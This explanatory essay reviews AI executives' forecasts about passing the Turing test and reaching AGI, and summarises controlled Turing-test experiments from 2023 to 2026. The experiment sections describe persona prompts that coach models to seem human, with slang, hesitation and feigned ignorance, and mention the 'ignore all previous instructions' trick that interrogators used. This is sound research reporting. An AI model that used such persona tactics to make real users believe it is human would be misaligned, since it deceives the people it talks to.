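Chen (2023), head of the financial-software company Runway, shared a rumour about GPT-5 on Twitter on 27 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that he had heard OpenAI would finish training GPT-5 that December and that the company expected it to reach AGI. He added that people would hotly debate whether it had, "which means it will". This is a poor inference, since people had also debated whether the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test.

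Chen named no source, and he weakened the claim in the same thread. He wrote that AGI with GPT-5 was not "a consensus belief within openai", but that "non zero people there" believed it, which could mean just one employee. When somebody objected that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not seem to agree, Chen answered that the model would reach AGI "for some reasonable definition of it". He based his own view on an experiment in which a language model was given a goal, wrote itself a list of tasks and worked through them in a loop.

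The forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2023 came from a journalist interpreting a rumour, not from Chen, who did not mention the test. The journalist wrote in Tom's Guide's *No, ChatGPT did not pass the Turing test* (2023) that a model with AGI could pass and that GPT-5 might make ChatGPT's answers indistinguishable from a real person's.

Bourne (2023) noted in *OpenAI in hot seat over GPT-4 successor ambitions* that OpenAI's leaders said at the time they had not begun to train GPT-5. The company released the model in August 2025. Chen's December date was almost certainly wrong, and the phrase "some reasonable definition" makes the rest of his forecast too vague to judge. His stake was modest. He invested in AI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had funded his company, according to MSPoweruser (2023).

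### An hour with a well-educated person

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, whose model Claude competes with ChatGPT. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast published on 8 August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked him when he expected something roughly human-level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. For a model that seems "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talks to it for an hour or so, he said, "I think that could happen in two or three years", that is, between August 2025 and August 2026.

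Patel called this a Turing test for an educated person, and Amodei did not object. But the user in Amodei's example presumably knows it is a model and judges only how educated it seems. Nobody has to tell a machine from a human. A model could therefore satisfy the user while admitting to being a machine. It could also fail Turing's game by showing far more knowledge than any one person has.

Amodei thought the main thing that could prevent such a model was a decision by companies or governments to slow down for safety. He also warned that the model might not transform the economy or take over AI research. A laboratory would gain little from a machine slightly better than the average person, because the laboratory needs help for its best experts. Companies would also need time to fit the machine into their work. In 1960, Herbert Simon had similarly distinguished what machines could do from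 what people would still be paid to do.

Amodei specified no judge or pass mark, so his forecast is too vague for a strict verdict, but it was probably met in the loose sense in which he stated it. By 2025, interrogators in controlled tests had taken one model for the human 73% of the time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, although those conversations lasted minutes rather than an hour. When Patel interviewed him again in 2026, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", which is a wide margin for a forecast of two or three years.

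Amodei stood to gain if people believed his forecast. Anthropic sold access to Claude, and he told Patel that he expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold, which investors would have to fund before the models existed.

### From prediction error to conversation

Amodei's confidence came largely from scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a text. Its prediction error, or loss, measures how surprised it is on average. For each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next. Researchers found that the loss falls smoothly as they increase computing power, the amount of training text and the size of the model. For computing power, the curve has roughly this form:

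loss = floor + a × (computing power)^(−b)

The floor comes from the part of the text that no model could predict. Researchers fit the constants a and b to small training runs, then use the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it. Amodei told Patel that such estimates were sometimes right to several significant figures, a precision he had not expected outside physics.

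The loss falls slowly as computing power grows because b is small. If b is 0.05, for example, a hundredfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss above the floor by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79. A loss of 2 bits per token above the floor would fall to about 1.6. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token would rise from 25% to 33%, ignoring the floor.

Nothing in the formula refers to conversation. Amodei himself said that the loss is very predictable but "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict". He compared the loss to the average weather and an ability to the weather on a particular day. As researchers train larger models, the ability to add numbers can appear abruptly. The probability that a model assigns to the right sum may already have risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, but its answers stay wrong until that probability is high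 enough for it to output the right sum.

An invented example shows how a machine that improves steadily could suddenly start passing the Turing test. Suppose every reply has the same independent risk of containing a revealing mistake, and the interrogator identifies the machine as soon as it makes one. A five-minute conversation contains 10 replies, and an hour-long one contains 120.

| Risk of a revealing mistake per reply | Machine survives five minutes | Machine survives an hour |
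|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 89% |

In this example, reducing the risk of a mistake from 10% to 1% lets the machine pass the short test, but it still fails most of the long ones. To predict when either result will occur, a forecaster would need to know how the risk of a mistake depends on the model's loss, and scaling laws do not give that relationship.

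Still, there was reason to expect better prediction to bring better conversation. Amodei argued that a model has to solve the problems in a text to predict it well. To continue "two plus two equals", it needs some arithmetic. If Mary puts something in a room and Chuck removes it while she is away, the model needs to keep track of what Mary believes. Amodei had first noticed steady gains from scale in speech recognition, which he began working on in 2014, and later saw them in computer games and robotics. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained to predict text, finally convinced him because it needed only a little extra training to do many other language tasks.

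Scaling laws were better evidence than Kurzweil had, because they connect computing power directly to a measured skill with language. The step from that skill to behaviour is still uncertain, but it is smaller than the one Turing and Kurzweil had to make.

Some of that behaviour does not follow from prediction. Amodei said that learning to predict text teaches a model facts but leaves open what it should do. Whether to admit to being a machine is one of those open choices. If a company trains a model to be an honest assistant, the model will immediately fail a Turing test, however low its loss, unless somebody gives it a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person.

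Amodei said scaling could stall if companies ran out of text or computing power, or if the models' design was unsuitable. Training might also reward a model too much for predicting common words and too little for the rare ones that matter most in, say, a difficult program. He thought each of these unlikely, though he acknowledged that the curves were already "starting to bend". The journalist Ezra Klein introduced a later interview with Amodei, which a blog reprints as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, by stressing that scaling laws are observations from a few years of data. Klein also called the relationship exponential, but the formula describes diminishing returns. Spending on computing power grew exponentially, and each further cut in a model's prediction error required multiplying that spending again.

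Amodei's "two or three years" was the judgement of someone who had watched the curve for years, and it did not come out of the formula either. He did not say at what level of loss a model would talk like an educated person, and he told Patel that he distrusted precise mathematical predictions of how AI would develop. The evidence supported the direction of his forecast much more strongly than its timing.

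In 2024, Dario Amodei said that people were "rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers" to very powerful AI within a few years (Fridman, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). This argument shifts the burden of proof to the doubters. Most early AI researchers also expected to overcome the obstacles they knew of within years, but then found others.

### Replacing the test

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman was running the AI company Inflection AI and was about to publish a book, *The Coming Wave*, in which he proposed a "modern Turing test". He had previously co-founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought for $650 million in 2014. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* describes the new test, in which an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. It must invent a product, write a plan for selling it online, find a manufacturer and list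 the item for sale. Suleyman had told Bloomberg that it was "totally unclear" whether passing the original test was a meaningful milestone, because it did not show what a system could understand or plan. Fortune reported, in a paraphrase, that he expected AI to pass the new test within two years.

His test measures planning and persistence, which a short conversation barely tests. But it lacks the human comparison that makes Turing's game informative. Most people would probably fail to turn $100,000 into $1 million, so a machine's failure would not show that it was below human level. Luck also matters. If a thousand AI systems each opened a shop, one might succeed because its product happened to become fashionable. A machine also cannot easily open a bank account by itself, so somebody has to decide how much human help to allow.

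Suleyman, who was still running Inflection AI, gave a later date in January 2024, when a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked him how long AI would need to pass an exam like the Turing test. He again described a machine that could invent, make and sell a product, and said he was "pretty sure" it would arrive "within the next five years, certainly before the end of the decade" (Business Insider, 2024).

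His two forecasts, made seven months apart, had different targets as well as different deadlines. The 2023 forecast was that a first machine would pass by June 2025. At Davos he predicted that by January 2029 the abilities would be "widely available for very cheap", perhaps even in open-source models, which normally takes longer. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a pass by June 2025, so the 2023 forecast counts as missed. The Davos forecast remains open. At Davos he also urged people to drop the definition of intelligence that "we've used for 20 years to excite the field" and look at what systems can do.

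Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at an economic forum at Stanford University on 1 March 2024. Lincoln Daily News' *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (2024) reports that he was asked how long it would take to create computers that can think like humans. Huang told the audience to imagine giving an AI "every single test that you can possibly imagine" and, according to Verdict, concluded, "I'm guessing in five years time, we'll do well on every single one."

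In Huang's example, someone gives the computer science industry a list of tests, and the industry has five years to prepare. Mastering any test announced in advance is a weaker achievement than handling whatever comes up. Huang also didn't say what score would count as doing "well". SIEPR's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2024), published by the Stanford institute that organised the forum, restates his forecast as passing "every test a human takes" and mentions exams for lawyers and doctors. Read literally, Huang's words include a strict Turing test, but he may not have meant to include one. He was unsure whether AI would be able to mimic the human mind, and said that people first had to agree on what success meant. His forecast runs until March 2029.

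Huang also predicted that the computing capability of AI systems would grow a millionfold in about ten years. That means doubling every six months, twice as fast as Kurzweil assumed in 2002. Over five years, computing power would grow about 1,000-fold. With the illustrative b of 0.05, the loss above the floor would fall by 29%, but we could not infer from this which tests a model could pass. Huang himself called his date a guess.

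His financial stake was large. SIEPR put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at more than 80% and its market value at $2 trillion, up from $1 trillion the previous June. If companies believed that more computing power would soon produce human-level results, they had a reason to buy more of his chips.

### "Whooshing by"

A 2016 *New Yorker* profile of Altman, quoted in Gruber (2023), lists a general AI system that could pass the Turing test among OpenAI's longer-term aims. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview from about October 2025, Altman said that "the popular conception of the Turing test sort of went whooshing by" and that people "freaked out" for a week or two, then carried on. On 6 November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) repeated the "whooshing by" remark and added that not much about the world had changed.

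This was a claim about the past, not a forecast, and whether it is right depends on the rules of the test. Altman acknowledged that people quibble over what the Turing test literally is. In another conversation that autumn, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he told Cowen that GPT-3, a model from 2020, was a first glimmer of the "spiritual Turing test". Neither the popular nor the spiritual version has an interrogator, a time limit or a pass mark. Machines had passed short controlled versions by then, but none had passed a test under rules like those of the Long Bet.

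Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, said in 2026 that AI "blew right through" the Turing test when ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and had since reached AGI, according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*. His date is probably too early, because the first ChatGPT ran on a much weaker model than the ones that later did well in controlled tests. As an investor in AI companies, he also benefits when people believe AI is progressing quickly.

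Altman told the a16z interviewers that his own equivalent of the Turing test had always been "when AI can do science". He predicted that in two years models would be "doing bigger chunks of science and making important discoveries". The *New Yorker* profile, published before models passed the Turing test, had already reported that he thought a true general AI should do more than pass it.

OpenAI was slightly more cautious a month later. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The 2026 forecast was easy to meet, because Altman had already told a16z that people using GPT-5 were reporting small new results in mathematics and other sciences. His own forecast of important discoveries runs until about October 2027. Both that forecast and OpenAI's for 2028 remain open, and judging them will require deciding which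 discoveries are important.

Altman was unusually open about OpenAI's financial stake in these forecasts. The company had decided to make "a very aggressive infrastructure bet" on data centres because it expected much better models, and he said it would not be so aggressive if it had only its current model. The investment also needed support from a large part of the industry, so other companies had to believe better models were coming too.

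### How AGI became the target

The move from the Turing test to AGI began long before machines could pass the test. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces the term "AGI" to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997. It spread in the 2000s among people who wanted to measure competence across many fields and considered imitation a parlour game. By the time a language model clearly passed a version of the Turing test in 2025, most executives were already predicting AGI instead.

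Altman complained that people kept raising the standard. In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, he says that ten years earlier "a lot of people" would have accepted a system like GPT-4 as AGI, but now they see a nice little chatbot. Researchers call this the AI effect, which the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up by defining AI as whatever machines have not done yet. There is some truth in Altman's complaint, but executives also changed the standard, from the Turing test to AGI. A claim of AGI is much harder to check, because it doesn't come with judges' verdicts and nobody has agreed on what evidence would settle it.

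In a February 2025 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman wrote that systems "that start to point to AGI are coming into view". Many researchers dismissed such talk as marketing. By early 2026, according to Windows Central, he was suggesting that AGI, too, "kinda went whooshing by". He admitted that "we never defined that" and suggested that people aim for superintelligence instead. Musser similarly observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term has moved away from its technical meaning.

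Altman treated the singularity in much the same way. Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, but Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman saw the transformation as starting while people were still in control and daily life seemed normal. With a change this gradual, the evidence might look the same whether it had already started or was still years away.

### Where the executives stood in 2026

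In February 2026, Wong (2026) compared AGI forecasts by the heads of the leading companies in The Atlantic's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*. Less than two years earlier, they had all expected AGI by the late 2020s, but they no longer agreed. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, and Amodei thought AGI could arrive by the end of 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said it might take another decade, and Altman thought it might already be here.

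The executives disagree partly about what they are predicting. Musk means a machine smarter than any human at anything. Amodei avoids the term AGI and speaks of "powerful AI", which would match Nobel laureates in most disciplines. Hassabis's standard is a system that could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. A machine that met any of these standards could very probably also pass a strict Turing test if its makers wanted it to, so each forecast also implies a rough latest date for passing that test.

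The table lists their main dated forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a blog post that collects and scores forecasts, supplies most of the quotations. The others come from Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) and from NDTV's *A Tale Of Two Strategies* and *AI Surpassing Humans Debate Heats Up As Google AI Boss Tightens Timeline*.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Status in October 2026 | Source |
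|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Musk, 2024 | AGI "probably next year, within two years" | 2026 | Missed for 2025; final deadline in 2026 | NDTV |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in 3 to 6 months | September 2025 | Missed | *2025 in AI predictions* |
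| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do all of a software engineer's work in 6 to 12 months | January 2027 | Open | Hindustan Times |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open, but undefined | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Suleyman, 2025 | AI that acts over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Too vague to judge | *2025 in AI predictions* |
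| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2030 | Open | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | 2030 | Open | NDTV |

Musk's forecasts are the easiest to fault. In 2024 he expected AI to surpass any single human in 2025, and in 2025 he predicted something more ambitious by the end of 2026. The blog post rates his forecast for 2025 "mostly false" but notes that it is hard to judge, because models were already better than most people at some tasks and much worse at others.

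Amodei's forecast about code is harder to judge. The blog post scores it as false because the number of lines is the wrong measure of who does the programming. Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that engineers at Anthropic were letting Claude write the code and then editing it. Even if this was true of Anthropic, his forecast was broader, and its deadline had passed four months earlier.

He was also asked at Davos about Anthropic's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027, and answered that "it's hard to know exactly when something will happen" but that he did not think the forecast would be far off. He relied less than in 2023 on the loss curve and more on a feedback loop, in which models that are good at programming and AI research help build better models, which speed up the research further. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that "all the leading labs" are focused on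 systems that accelerate their own development, and that these bring risks as well as speed.

I. J. Good had relied on the same idea when he forecast an ultraintelligent machine in 1965. Unlike Good, the companies could observe the beginnings of such a loop by 2026. But Amodei said the open question was "how fast that loop closes". The loop may be slow if research also depends on experiments, chips and factories that AI cannot speed up as much, and past scaling curves do not measure this.

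Hassabis's predicted dates have changed less than the headlines suggest. In 2025 he said "3-5 years", which meant 2028 to 2030. In May 2026 NDTV reported that he now expected AGI in 2029 or 2030 and presented this as a tighter timeline. In October, Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, reported another cut, which would mean late 2028 to late 2029. A single story in a minor outlet is weak evidence, but even if it is accurate, the new range lies entirely within the 2025 one, and most of the apparent change comes from time passing.

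Hassabis claims to have kept to one date for much longer. He told the 20VC podcast, as The Decoder reports, that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, and that this was "pretty much on track" with his co-founder Shane Legg's 2010 forecast that AGI would take twenty years. He also thought AGI still required several major advances, including better memory, long-term planning and the ability to keep learning. Armstrong and Sotala would call these insights, the kind of progress that is hardest to put a date on. As head of Google's AI laboratory, Hassabis has a clear stake in people believing that AGI is near, but he gave the latest date of the four.

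## 2023–2026: what controlled tests found

Altman and Andreessen meant a Turing test without rules, but from 2023 researchers were testing language models under set rules. The largest test was an online game called *Human or Not?*, which more than 1.5 million people played. Each player typed with a hidden partner for two minutes and then guessed whether the partner was a person or a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players guessed right in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a bot.

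The game gave players little evidence for telling bots from people. They took strict turns and wrote short messages under a time limit, and the designers had given the bots life stories, slang and deliberate mistakes. Some bots left mid-conversation. Human players could also pretend to be bots, as *A Rigorous Turing Test* points out, which made real people harder to recognise. Players still did better than chance, so the bots as a group did not pass.

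Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran five-minute two-party tests. In one, according to Wellyanto and colleagues, GPT-4 with its best prompt convinced interrogators it was human in 49.7% of games, while human witnesses did so in 66%. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that GPT-4 reached 54% and its successor GPT-4o 77% in later tests. Two-party scores have no fixed baseline. In three-party tests, interrogators had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

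### The three-party test of 2025

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their own university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 284 played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes in total to question both. The median conversation had eight messages, or about four questions to each witness, barely more than the judges asked at the Royal Society in 2014.

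The machines were GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 from Meta, GPT-4o and ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and Llama played both with and without a persona prompt. The software delayed each machine's reply according to the length of the messages, so that speed would not give it away. These were the win rates over 1,023 games:

| Machine witness | Prolific | Undergraduates | Overall |
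|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

ELIZA, the simple control that Jones and Bergen had asked for in 2024, scored well below 50%, so interrogators were not clicking at random.

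ELIZA's 23% is still high for such a simple program. If every interrogator had either recognised it or guessed blindly, nearly half must have guessed. But some wrote that they chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Guessing only pulls scores towards 50%, so it cannot account for GPT-4.5's 73%.

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a person because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI talk. A machine can sound more like an interrogator's idea of a person, and less like their idea of an AI, than a real student who writes stiffly.

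The evidence for Llama is weaker. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators were not significantly better than chance at identifying the human, a standard that is easy to meet with a small sample. On Prolific, even GPT-4.5 without the persona prompt met it, with a win rate of 42% in 76 games. Only GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt beat the human witnesses in both groups.

The experiment avoided two faults of the Royal Society contest. Jones and Bergen chose their models and prompt in a pilot study of seven models and five prompts, then tested that choice in new games, whereas the University of Reading announced the best of five results from the contest itself. Jones and Bergen also registered their hypotheses in advance and published the full transcripts. They first released the five-minute results in March 2025 as *Large language models pass the Turing test*. The version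 that the journal PNAS published in May 2026 added a longer test and had a narrower title.

By early 2025, Turing's 1950 forecast had come true, about 25 years late. He had expected interrogators to be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes, and they were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt. Even without that prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama met his figure overall, though not among the undergraduates. In 1952 he said a machine would need at least 100 years to stand any chance, which now looks too cautious, at least for short games.

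### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined questions about chess, sums and sonnets. Interrogators in 2025 mostly made small talk (in 61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences (50%). In 19% of games, they asked outright whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

The most accurate interrogators did something strange. Some typed nonsense, and others told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a standard trick against language models. Few people tried this trick, and they may have been better interrogators anyway, so it may have helped less than it seems. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

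Kapor had counted on questions about human experience to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that such questions fail because the models have read so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face. But an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gives Kapor some support. The model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor's smart judge may need first-hand experience of the subject, and few of the interrogators in San Diego would have asked about anything that specific.

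When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Verdicts were more accurate when they were based on how directly a witness dealt with questions, or on something the witness didn't know. Neither age, knowledge of language models, nor frequent chatbot use consistently made people better at the task. The undergraduates did somewhat better than the Prolific group, perhaps because they could ask a supposed fellow student about lunch spots on campus.

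### Why an honest and helpful model fails

Companies train chatbots to be truthful and useful, and both traits make them fail the Turing test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models".

Permission to lie was not enough, however. Even the models without a persona prompt were told to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given the rules of the game and some recent news. With only that prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games. Helpfulness presumably explains many of the losses. A good assistant answers whatever it can, fully and in correct sentences, so it is easy to pick out as the witness who knows everything and never makes a typing error.

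The persona prompt instructed the model to act as a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. It doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model. A machine's failure with a plain prompt is therefore poor evidence that it could not pass with a different one.

Some people will object that a machine that needs such coaching has not really passed. Jones and Bergen reply that every program follows instructions somebody wrote, and that a company could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They also argue that stylistic tricks cannot make a machine win, though they may keep it from losing, because the interrogator is choosing between the machine and a real person who is also trying to seem human.

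*A Rigorous Turing Test* compares the persona of Eugene Goostman with the prompts in the earlier two-party tests, which instructed the model to be young and a bit sassy, to know little and to be bad at mathematics. The personas are similar, but Goostman won only a third of its games, while GPT-4.5 won nearly three quarters.

A better objection is that Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old but gave the human witnesses no such instruction. They concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been told to do the same. This weakens the claim that the machine was better than people at seeming human, but has less effect on the claim that interrogators could not identify the human.

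Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but are not so good at working out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen's May 2026 experiment suggests that this was changing. They described their planned Turing test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it for a suitable prompt. Its prompt described an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who forgets details, hesitates and sometimes dodges a question. It also named habits to avoid, including lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly approval and understanding everything too quickly.

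### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new people from Prolific and conversations fixed at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona prompt. Across 396 games, the win rates were 59% for GPT-5, 56% for Llama and 17% for ELIZA. The median conversation was now 22 messages long. Both language models passed by the same standard as before, and GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was of borderline statistical significance.

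The extra time may have lowered Llama's score, even though its 56% matches its overall score in the five-minute games. That earlier score includes the undergraduates, who were harder to fool. Among Prolific participants alone, Llama fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Both drops are what one would expect if more time helps interrogators, but neither is conclusive. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as Llama's about one time in nine.

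*A Rigorous Turing Test* also notes that the machines won by less in the longer games, and asks what would happen with no time limit. GPT-5's score cannot help answer that, because nobody tested GPT-5 for five minutes or GPT-4.5 for fifteen.

### One mistake in 37 games

Sharon Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand had tried removing the time limit. They designed their experiment, described in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. The interrogator and witnesses sat in separate rooms on campus, and the interrogator typed to the two witnesses, each on a separate laptop. After a practice round, they could talk for as long as they liked. The interrogator then labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Each person played only once, and nobody from the computer science or philosophy departments could take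 part in this game.

The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, and 36 of 37 interrogators identified it correctly.

The team also ran 37 games of Turing's original kind, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in 16 of them, or 43%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two results, but the abstract and the statistics make clear which is which.) The 43% figure is a rare measurement of the baseline that Copeland thinks Turing intended. Its margin of error runs from 28% to 59%, which counts against the assumption in *What Next?* that interrogators in the man-woman game are right about 70% of the time.

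The paper concludes that claims that a machine has passed are premature and suggests that short time limits may explain the reported passes. Time limits alone are not a good explanation, because the games against GPT-4-Turbo lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as the games in which GPT-5 and Llama later passed. The length of a game also did not predict whether the interrogator would be right, although one mistake in 37 games is too little to learn much from.

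The choice of model probably mattered more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the team chose it over GPT-4 because it cost less. Similar models also did poorly in other three-party tests. GPT-4o won only 21% of its games in San Diego, and in a small experiment with seven-minute games, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 nine times out of ten.

The prompt can't have helped either. It told the model to be a student at the University of Canterbury and to make frequent grammatical mistakes, but also to answer "in formal language" in no more than two sentences. Formal prose full of errors is an odd way for a student to chat, and unlike the slang that worked in San Diego. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, as if thinking and typing, which a language model cannot do by itself. Unless the software added a pause, as Jones and Bergen's did, instant replies may have exposed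 the machine.

The interrogators also had some advantages. They had practised, they sat in a quiet room with a single game to play, and they could ask the supposed student about a campus they knew. The gap between the win rates of GPT-4-Turbo (3%) and GPT-4o (21%) is too large to be luck, so if the two models are about equally good at the game, the setting or the prompt must have made some difference.

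*A Rigorous Turing Test* raises the possibility that other language models would fail too. That seems unlikely for the models and prompts that raised the win rate so much in San Diego, but nobody has run the Canterbury version with one of them. In Canterbury, the man in the man-woman game caused errors in 57% of games, which is Copeland's baseline. In San Diego, GPT-4.5 caused errors in 73% of its games, GPT-5 in 59% and Llama in 56%. This comparison is rough because the interrogators and time limits differed. It cannot settle whether a machine has met Turing's own criterion, but it does not suggest that machines cannot reach the baseline.

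### Thirty-six games in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected a language model to do worse in Finnish because models learn from much less Finnish text than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They registered a prediction that Finns would recognise ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance.

Thirty-six people completed the experiment online. Each interrogated two witnesses, a person and the model, while also serving as a witness for someone else. Interrogators sent each question to both witnesses and saw the two answers together. They gave their final verdict after at least three questions. Seventeen of the 36 verdicts were correct and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because those interrogators had marked themselves as uncertain.

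Of the 33 interrogators who decided, 52% were right, which the researchers report as a pass. Guessing would produce about the same result, but with so small a sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. A machine that interrogators can identify two times in three might well have produced the same score.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the average interrogator asked only five questions, so most of that time must have gone on waiting and on answering other people's questions. The test was therefore probably less demanding than its length suggests. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could match it. This removed a clue that might have had nothing to do with the model's ability to talk like a Finn, but it may have made the machine's task easier.

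The interrogators' mistakes are more informative than the final score. In 23 of the judgements they made after individual questions, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. They didn't know that the model had learned to write the way people talk. Interrogators who looked for signs of a personal life, or for known weaknesses of language models, did better.

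### Differences that people miss

A machine can pass because it converses like a person or because interrogators overlook the differences. An ordinary Turing test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between them in *Beyond pass or fail* by giving the same task to people, language models and a simple statistical program.

Researchers collected short written answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to questions about stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. Each of 3,824 participants then saw pairs of answers, one from a human and one from a machine, and had to pick out the human's or, in another version of the task, the machine's. The participants could not ask questions, so this was not a Turing test in the usual sense.

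Zhao and colleagues measured performance with d′, a score that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling two things apart. When people had to pick the human answer, d′ was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. That is a fall from 71–78% correct to 55–58%, depending on how the score is converted. Against GPT-5, people did better when they had to pick the machine's answer, with a d′ of 0.77.

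The statistical program used only features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-5 was also very good at telling them apart, with a d′ of about 2, whereas GPT-4 had done worse than people. GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones than GPT-4's, but many differences remained that readers failed to use.

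The same holds for real conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games in San Diego and asked them to identify the human witness. The original interrogators had identified the human in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, did so in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI text from the probability of its words, did so in 89%.

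The persona prompt misled the language models as well as the people:

| Accuracy of | Witness without persona prompt | Witness with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero did about equally well in both cases, but it recognised ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised it every time. GPTZero seems to detect language models rather than machines in general. Hager and colleagues also warn that the best models are newer than the witnesses they judged and may have seen text from those witnesses during training.

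Turing's rules call for a human interrogator, so a machine can pass even though a program can find differences between its words and a person's. A pass here means only that ordinary people could not find those differences in a few minutes. A person who learned what to look for might do much better.

### Has a machine passed?

Jones and Bergen write that a machine has passed the Turing test for the first time, while *A Rigorous Turing Test* calls such claims premature. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because they tested different machines with different instructions. GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed in Canterbury, and GPT-4.5 clearly passed in San Diego. The remaining dispute is whether a few minutes with untrained interrogators is enough to count as a Turing test.

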